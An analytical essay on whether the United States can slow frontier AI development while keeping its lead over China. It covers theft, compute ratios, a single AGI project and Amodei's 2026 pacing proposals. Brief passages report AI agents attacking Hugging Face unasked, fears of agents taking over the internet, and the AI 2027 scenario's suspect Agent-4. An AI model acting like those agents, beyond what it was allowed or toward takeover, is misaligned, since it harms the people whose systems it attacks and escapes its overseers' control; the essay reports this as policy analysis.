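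David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 was about eight months. If the leader worked at half the pace of Chinese developers, a lead of six to nine months would last 12 to 18. But both estimates measure how far behind Chinese developers have been, while the formula uses the time they will take to reach the current American level. If AI tools nearly triple the speed of their research, they could do what used to take eight months in three. A leader working at half their new pace would then have six months instead of 16.

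That speed-up would probably come just when a careful developer wanted to pause. Systems that can do AI research would help a rival catch up, and they are also among those the developer would most want to study before continuing.

### What theft does to a lead

If a rival steals the leader's best model, the lead shrinks to the time the rival needs to get the model running, plus whatever progress the leader has made since the stolen version. If theft cuts an eight-month lead to two months, a leader working at half the rival's pace has four months before the rival catches up, instead of 16.

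Theft during a slowdown also shortens it considerably. A project with an eight-month lead can work at half pace for 16 months before a rival working at full pace catches up. After six months, its lead is down to five months. If the rival then steals a model and cuts the lead to one month, the project can continue at half pace for only two more months, so the slowdown lasts eight months instead of 16.

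Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that planners should reduce their estimate of a lead to account for possible theft. If there is a 50% chance that theft cuts an eight-month lead to two months, the average lead is five months. This average is a poor guide to planning because a leader working at half pace would have either 16 months or four before its lead ran out. It may not know which unless it detects the theft.

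A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it. After the theft in *AI 2027*, DeepCent has a model close to OpenBrain's but works at half OpenBrain's speed. Security protects the head start, and chip controls limit how fast a rival can use a stolen model.

Theft of methods is harder to prevent than theft of models. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) compares the size of a model, about two terabytes, with that of a month's most valuable research insights, which could fit in one kilobyte, little enough for an employee to memorise. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had access to such insights in 2024, and assumes, based on the Manhattan Project's record, that about 0.5% of them, or five people, were passing secrets to a foreign power. A regular supply of stolen methods would let the rival keep pace with the leader.

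Improving security also takes time. Dean expects that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to move from stopping criminal groups to stopping the most capable states. Most current estimates of the lead are shorter than that. A project that waits for dangerous capabilities to appear before improving its security would probably be too late.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But Forethought points out that it would also attract more serious attacks, and earlier. A government could instead require or provide strong security at several companies. Forethought concludes that it is unclear whether merging the projects would make theft less likely.

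### Rivals that speed up or attack

Announcing a single project could lead China to create its own. A leader working at half speed loses half a month of its lead each month, so an eight-month lead lasts 16 months. If the rival works 50% faster in response, the leader loses a full month each month, and the lead lasts only eight months. Forethought thinks China might merge its companies more quickly and efficiently than the US. In that case, centralising might not increase the American lead, and could even reduce it.

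The main reply is that China has less compute to pool. In *AI 2027*, merging the American companies more than doubles OpenBrain's compute, while nearly all of China's compute is only a fifth of the new total. That reply depends on chip controls working and on China not finding another way to reduce the American advantage, such as blockading Taiwan.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a different objection with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They doubted that a rival would let another country build a system that could dominate it. The rival could sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres. They expected the threat of sabotage to deter any country from seeking a decisive lead, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea that nuclear powers deter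 each other.

Katzke and Futerman make this objection using the assumptions of those who favor racing. If superintelligence would defeat every other military, including nuclear forces, then a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack before the project finishes. They consider three ways to avoid this and see a problem with each. The rival could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The leader could hide its progress, but chips, electricity use and staff are hard to conceal. Or the rival could think it has a good chance of winning, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

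A lead large enough to allow a long slowdown could also be large enough to provoke a rival to attack, which is a serious problem for the lead-time argument. Espionage makes the problem worse, because spies erase the lead if they can steal the leader's work, and if they can't, the rival has fewer alternatives to force. Moving the whole project to a few secure sites would protect its secrets but make it easier to destroy.

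Supporters can answer that an attack is also very dangerous for the attacker, which may prefer to bargain. A slowdown could help, since a leader that stops short of superintelligence gives its rival less reason to strike immediately. But the rival would need to see that the leader had slowed down, and secrecy makes that difficult.

The argument also applies less if AI improves gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that other countries could then keep up and that nobody would gain a decisive advantage. This would weaken the motive for an attack, but also the reason for a single project.

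One proposal is an agreement between the two countries not to build superintelligence. Its proponents think both countries would prefer this to a race. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. For a country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back has an expected payoff of 10*q* and racing has one of 1 + *q*, so it should hold back if *q* is greater than 1/9.

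That low figure comes from the very high payoff for cooperation. If both countries got 3 instead of 10 for cooperating, each would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back before doing so itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives similar examples and warns readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs. Supporters of racing also order them differently, because they think each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States would rationally build superintelligence, because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Their alternative therefore depends on inspections reliable enough to lower that 20% chance.

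### Power inside the single project

An American project meant to defend democracy against China could end democracy in the United States. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a project could dominate other countries, whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the government, would also find a coup much easier.

Forethought considers this the main reason not to merge Western projects. With several projects, companies compete to sell their best systems, so other people and organisations get access to them. Rival experts can also notice if a company secretly trains its AI to serve a few insiders. A single project would have less reason to sell access and fewer outsiders able to check its work, and it would probably work more closely with the government.

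Careful design could reduce the danger. A central project could train the basic models and test their safety, while private companies adapted and sold them. Outside bodies could see the project's capabilities and risk assessments, and the law could bar it from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project was powerful, because a government can repeal a rule more easily than it can replace a competitor. In *AI 2027*, the 10 to 20 executives and officials who oversee the merged project can read each other's conversations with its models, but some of them still fantasise about taking over the world.

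The case for merging depends on how one weighs the political dangers of a single project against the danger from AI itself. Forethought's analysis puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates, and describes its view that merging is "probably net bad" as very uncertain. Someone who puts that chance at 50%, and thinks a single project would reduce it substantially, could accept the analysis's account of the political dangers and still favour merging.

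They also think regulation could restrain several Western companies without merging them. Companies could agree to slow down together, an idea that gained support in 2026. Competition sometimes helps safety too, since companies examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), however, argues that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, because even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe.

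### Whether the leader would slow down

In the race model, the leader always spends its whole lead on safety because it knows exactly how likely a disaster is, gets nothing if one happens, and gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real project would have to act on disputed evidence, and its leaders might want a wider margin for profit or military power.

The Manhattan Project suggests that a project can continue after the original reason for it has gone. Many of its scientists had been motivated by fear of a German bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the United States still tested its first bomb in July. It did so even though the physicist Edward Teller had earlier feared that such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The comparison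 is imperfect, because the war with Japan continued and calculations had shown that ignition was very unlikely.

A single project could make slowing down politically harder. If a government merges its AI companies to beat China, officials who later propose a pause will seem to be abandoning the merger's purpose. Forethought thinks this could make a pause less likely even if the merger produced a larger lead.

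The government could set conditions for a slowdown in advance, such as particular test results, and give an outside body the power to enforce them. This would help most when the evidence was clear. In *AI 2027*, some researchers and executives call the evidence against Agent-4 inconclusive, and the chief executive suggests extra training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee's vote to slow down would have been tied if one member had changed sides.

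Even in that ending, the restraint does not last. Once OpenBrain is ahead again in February 2028, its AI offers the president three strategies, including a deal with China that would give both countries more time, but the president chooses to race.

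## The 2026 proposal to slow down while keeping the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a way to turn a lead into time for safety work without combining AI companies into a single project. The companies would develop frontier AI more slowly than they could, while the United States tightened export controls to keep its lead over China. He called the slowdown "pacing" and distinguished it from a pause because companies would keep training new models.

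The essay appeared on 12 September. According to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Amodei has a commercial interest in both the slowdown and the export controls. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect that position, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

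### Why slow down, and in what steps

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Two things changed his mind in 2026. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. That summer, OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

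His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

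The second step soon faced obstacles. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) noted that President Trump had shown no interest and might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. The companies also had not agreed on what to limit. Two months later, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still thought nobody knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it.

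### The speed limits

Amodei became more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a significantly better model to develop the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to set a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

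The progress lost to a wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose a company trains four such models a year, and each makes research 25% faster than the last. During a wait, research runs at four-fifths of the speed it could have reached, so the company would lose about 11 days of progress a year if it waited 14 days for each model, and 48 to 72 days if it waited 60 to 90. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 28 days a year with the 14-day wait and 120 to 180 with the longer one. The rule slows research only a little while AI contributes modestly to it, but much more once self-improvement is under way.

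In September, Amodei had considered pacing AI development either by limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. By November he preferred thresholds because, as Parekh explained in a second article, they reward a company for making its models safer. A government agency could stop a training run as well as a release. Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman published a proposal the same day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but did not say who would enforce them.

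Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead, which Amodei put at rarely more than six to 12 months. But the national lead depends on the best American model, so Anthropic's delay may not shorten it if OpenAI or Google continues training new models. The pause in releases could make the lead look shorter on public tests without changing what American companies have built. It also leaves Chinese developers fewer new models to distil.

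### Why the plan includes export controls

According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked Washington in September to keep advanced AI chips and chip-making machines out of China and to act against smuggling and remote access. In November he supported three export-control bills, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

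Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argued democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This limit conflicts with his other figures, because he wanted an extra year or two but the lead was only six to 12 months. With equal resources, a leader working at half its rival's pace could stay ahead for 12 to 24 months, but it would delay its own progress by only six to 12 months. To delay by one to two years without falling behind, it would need a lead of the same length.

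That is the lead Anthropic had said in May that the United States could secure.

### What supports 12 to 24 months

Anthropic wrote in its policy paper *2028* that if the United States and its allies acted quickly, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". They would have to stop smuggling and remote access, close gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment, and curb distillation. Anthropic estimated that the lead was then "at least several months". It did not explain how it arrived at the 12-24 month range.

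Anthropic's main evidence concerned compute. One study it cited estimated that with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute triples or quadruples each year, that ratio equals a lead of 21 to 26 months. The top of Anthropic's range is therefore roughly the lead America would have if China's models were as far behind as its compute.

Chinese developers have never been that far behind. Parrack thinks the compute ratio is about nine to one today, which equals a lead of 19 to 24 months, yet the government estimated that May that Chinese models were eight months behind. If Chinese developers kept making up the same share of the compute lead, raising the ratio from nine to 11 would lengthen the lag in models only to about nine months. Most of the extra lead would have to come from making it harder for them to copy American work.

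An eight-month American lead in May 2026 would grow to 12 months by the start of 2028 if Chinese developers advanced at four-fifths of the American pace, but to 24 months only if they advanced at one-fifth. By the end of 2028, the lead would reach 12 months if they advanced at seven-eighths of the American pace and 24 months if they advanced at half. A 12-month lead is plausible because Epoch AI has measured lags of up to 14 months since 2023, but a 24-month lead would be longer than any it has measured.

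These calculations also assume that American companies keep working at full speed. In May Anthropic described how to build a lead, and by September its chief executive wanted to use one to slow down. The United States could build its lead while slowing down only if export controls slowed Chinese developers by more than American developers slowed themselves.

### Nine times the compute

In October, Parrack, writing for Forethought, argued that the lead in months was the wrong thing to count. He assumed that pacing would be good for safety and asked whether the United States could do it and still keep its lead. He concluded that it could, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, worth a lead of several years, rather than being a few months ahead in research.

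More compute lets a lab run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. But research speeds up by less than the increase in compute, because some experiments cannot start until others finish. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI.

These two figures imply a simple rule. If speed is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*, then:

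3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

A lab's speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of its compute, so it needs about four times the compute to work twice as fast. The table applies this rule to an American lab that reserves some of its compute for safety, security or serving customers.

| Share of the US lab's compute spent on research | Research speed (Chinese lab = 1) | Share left over |
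|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.87 | none |
| 75% | 1.62 | 25% |
| 57% | 1.41 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.32 | 50% |
| 29% | 1.00 | 71% |

The American lab has 3.5 times its rival's compute, so it could match its rival's speed with 29% of what it has. This holds whether or not speed grows with the square root of compute, because two equally capable labs with equal compute should work at the same speed. The square root matters for smaller cuts. Under it, a lab that gives up half its compute loses only 29% of its speed. Parrack suggests spending about twice what China does on research. The American lab would then use 57% of its compute and still gain about five months on its rival each year.

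He added that the United States could deploy at least nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China, even if the two countries' models were equally good. He calculated that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment. That figure assumes that all American labs together use no more compute for research than China does. If four American labs each used as much as China, the ratio would be 14.

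Pacing might also slow development less than it seems to. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and Parrack thinks steadier work could avoid some of these setbacks. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many it would avoid.

### If China pools its compute, or the controls fail

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. The first is that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. The American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as the leading Chinese lab, so the effect of pooling depends on how much of China's compute that Chinese lab already has. If it has a fifth, the American lab has 70% as much compute as all of China, and a Chinese project using all of China's compute would work about 20% faster than the American lab at full speed. If the Chinese lab has more than 29%, the American lab stays ahead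 even if China pools everything.

China probably wouldn't put all its compute into one project, because it would have to stop serving other customers. The United States could also respond by pooling some of its own compute. A ninth of the US total would match all of China's, but that could be more than any one American lab owns. If so, the companies would need legal permission to pool resources, or a government willing to arrange it.

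The second objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. The next table assumes that the American lab's edge changes in proportion to the national ratio. Rhodium's scenarios include ratios from 12 to 1 down to 3 to 1.

| US to Chinese compute | US lab's edge in compute | Research speed (Chinese lab = 1) | Share of its compute the US lab needs to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 1 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 21% |
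| 9 to 1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 29% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 86% |

At 3 to 1, the American lab could spare only 14% of its compute without letting its rival gain. By Parrack's own reasoning, pacing would then be nearly unworkable, so his case depends on export controls as much as Amodei's does. His case also depends on security. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or methods, and he counts time to improve security as a benefit of pacing.

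Third, the United States might lose its lead by accident. American companies can test a Chinese model only once they have access to it, so they might discover too late that they had slowed down too much. If China got four months ahead and both sides' AI tools were equally useful, an American lab that returned to full speed would need four to five months to catch up. But the Chinese lab's AI would be better by then, which would speed up its research. If better AI made Chinese research 1.9 times as fast, it would cancel the entire advantage from American compute.

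### Whether a slower America would also slow China

The 1.9-fold speed estimate fits the past poorly. If American labs had been working 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones since 2023, the lag would have grown by more than five months a year. Epoch AI puts the average lag over that period at seven months and finds no such growth. The American edge in compute may have been smaller in earlier years, and Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. But Chinese developers have probably also kept up by copying.

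A country that slows down gives up less of its lead if its followers learn from its models, because they slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this argument for slowing down in the United States first, without waiting for an agreement with China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal. Suppose Chinese labs copy each American advance after eight months but could progress only about half as fast on their own. American labs could then slow to about half speed before the gap began to close.

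*America First* points out that people in the usual debate sometimes make two inconsistent claims, that the United States must coordinate with China because China could overtake it, and that China cannot produce a frontier model without American help. If the second claim is right, the United States could slow down for some time on its own. The evidence partly supports both claims. Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips and models, but several have trained models within months of the frontier, and nobody has tested how fast they would progress if American companies slowed down.

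### Would pacing hand China the lead?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down self-sabotage. He argues that a country can win in AI by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. He doesn't estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose on the way to superintelligence, so he does not answer Parrack's figures.

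His point about open-weight models is harder to dismiss. China already leads in these models. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Rules that require a developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would prevent open-weight releases. If those rules applied only in the United States, developers elsewhere would build on Chinese models, and more compute for American companies would not change that.

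Scott Alexander had answered the general charge in November 2025, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He divided the race into compute, models and applications, and estimated that America had ten times China's compute. He argued that the effect of safety rules was small compared with that gap. The square-root rule supports his argument, since it implies that an American lab using a tenth of its compute for safety testing would slow its research by about 5%.

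However, Alexander was writing before the pacing proposals, and his argument works best for rules that require companies to spend money or use chips. A waiting period or a blocked training run delays a company instead. A company with ten times the compute can easily do ten times the testing, but a 90-day waiting period would delay it just as long as a company with less.

### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

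Jensen Huang has argued for years that America should keep selling chips to China. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, which leaves room for some limits on sales.

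His first principle supports the familiar argument that controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. If so, the controls that are supposed to make it possible to slow down without losing the lead would reduce the compute ratio that slowing down depends on.

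Anthropic replied that better methods multiply the value of compute but do not replace it, and that finding them also takes compute. It cited an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. He presumably wants to buy the chips, so his testimony is good evidence that they are valuable but weaker evidence that importing them would not slow that progress.

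For pacing, timing matters more than the final result, because a slowdown in 2027 needs a high ratio in 2027. Controls that raise the ratio then but lower it after 2030 would help Amodei's plan if the dangerous period comes early. If that period comes in the 2030s, Huang's approach would look better.

### What a lead in AI would be worth

Amodei supports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Amodei adds that Chinese projects would take risks with the control of AI that American companies were avoiding. If those projects succeeded anyway, he says, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

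Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, objects that Amodei never defines the lead or shows how it would produce military dominance. A country can be ahead in benchmarks, cyberattack, robotics, factories or the use of AI in schools and hospitals, and there may be no country ahead in all of them. Drones need minerals, components, factories and trained units as well as AI. Bauschard would replace the question of who leads with narrower ones, such as whether one side can attack the other's weapons systems in ways the other cannot detect or repair, and whether that advantage would outlast the next model release.

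Published estimates of the lead support this criticism, since the same Chinese model can be close to the frontier in mathematics and far behind in hacking. A general lag of eight months is therefore weak evidence about any particular weapon. Anthropic partly concedes the point in its paper. It treats domestic adoption of AI, distribution abroad and political stability as separate areas of competition, and accepts that China could make up for having weaker models by using them sooner and more widely.

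The objection is weaker against Amodei's other argument. If an uncontrollable AI system would endanger everyone, it matters who first develops AI that powerful and how careful they are, even if the system would be useless for building drones. But this argument depends on American companies being more careful, and the incident that helped persuade Amodei to slow down happened at one of them. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories and armies.

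### Asking for cooperation while tightening controls

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. The foreign ministry called it fearmongering. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei accepted the eventual need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead.

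An agreement to slow down would require China to accept second place. It might do so if its leaders feared AI itself more than they feared falling behind, or if the United States offered something in return. Chips are the obvious thing to offer, but Amodei wants talks while "holding the line on export controls", which rules them out. Anthropic argued in May that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Although a large lead gives Washington more influence, it also makes Beijing more likely to suspect that an agreement is meant to preserve that lead.

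Some cooperation is still possible despite the controls. During a Chinese state visit in September, the two governments established a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much easier to agree on than pacing because neither side has to give anything up. Leicht and Singer think China's position could change if its companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models, but they warn that the science of verifying such agreements is at an early stage. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that the two governments use their talks to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. This work could begin before either side agreed to slow down.

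### How self-improvement changes the value of a lead

Amodei and his critics mostly discuss the lead as if a month were always worth the same amount, but recursive self-improvement would change that. Suppose a leader takes eight months to build its next generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The following three generations then take four months, two months and one month. A follower with the same resources starts four months later. The table shows the month in which the leader and the follower finish each generation. In the third column, the leader has to wait two months before using each new model for research and relies on older ones until then.

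| Generation | Leader without a wait | Leader with a two-month wait | Follower without a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 19 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 15.75 | 20 | 19.75 |

If the leader does not wait, it stays four months ahead but makes more and more progress in that time. It is one generation ahead when it finishes its second generation and five ahead when it finishes its sixth, because the follower still has only its first. A four-month lead is therefore decisive if five generations are enough to disable the rival's projects or defend against anything it could build.

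The same lead could also be worthless. If the follower steals the sixth generation, it makes up five generations at once. If the leader stops to check whether its sixth generation is safe, it has only about four months before the follower has one too. The leader would also be studying a system far more advanced than any it had studied before. Being first also does not help if the leader cannot control what it has built.

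The third column shows the risk of a speed limit that only one side follows. The two-month wait sets the leader back only one month by the second generation, but the follower has overtaken it by the sixth. A large compute advantage could prevent this by letting the leader build each generation faster. Otherwise the follower would have to observe a similar limit, which is why Amodei's third step matters most if self-improvement is fast.

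Research speed would not keep doubling so regularly, because training runs and experiments take time however clever the researchers are. Parrack's square-root rule is one estimate of how strongly compute limits research. The more chips and experiments slow research, the more slowly a lead in months turns into a lead in generations, and the safer it is to slow down.
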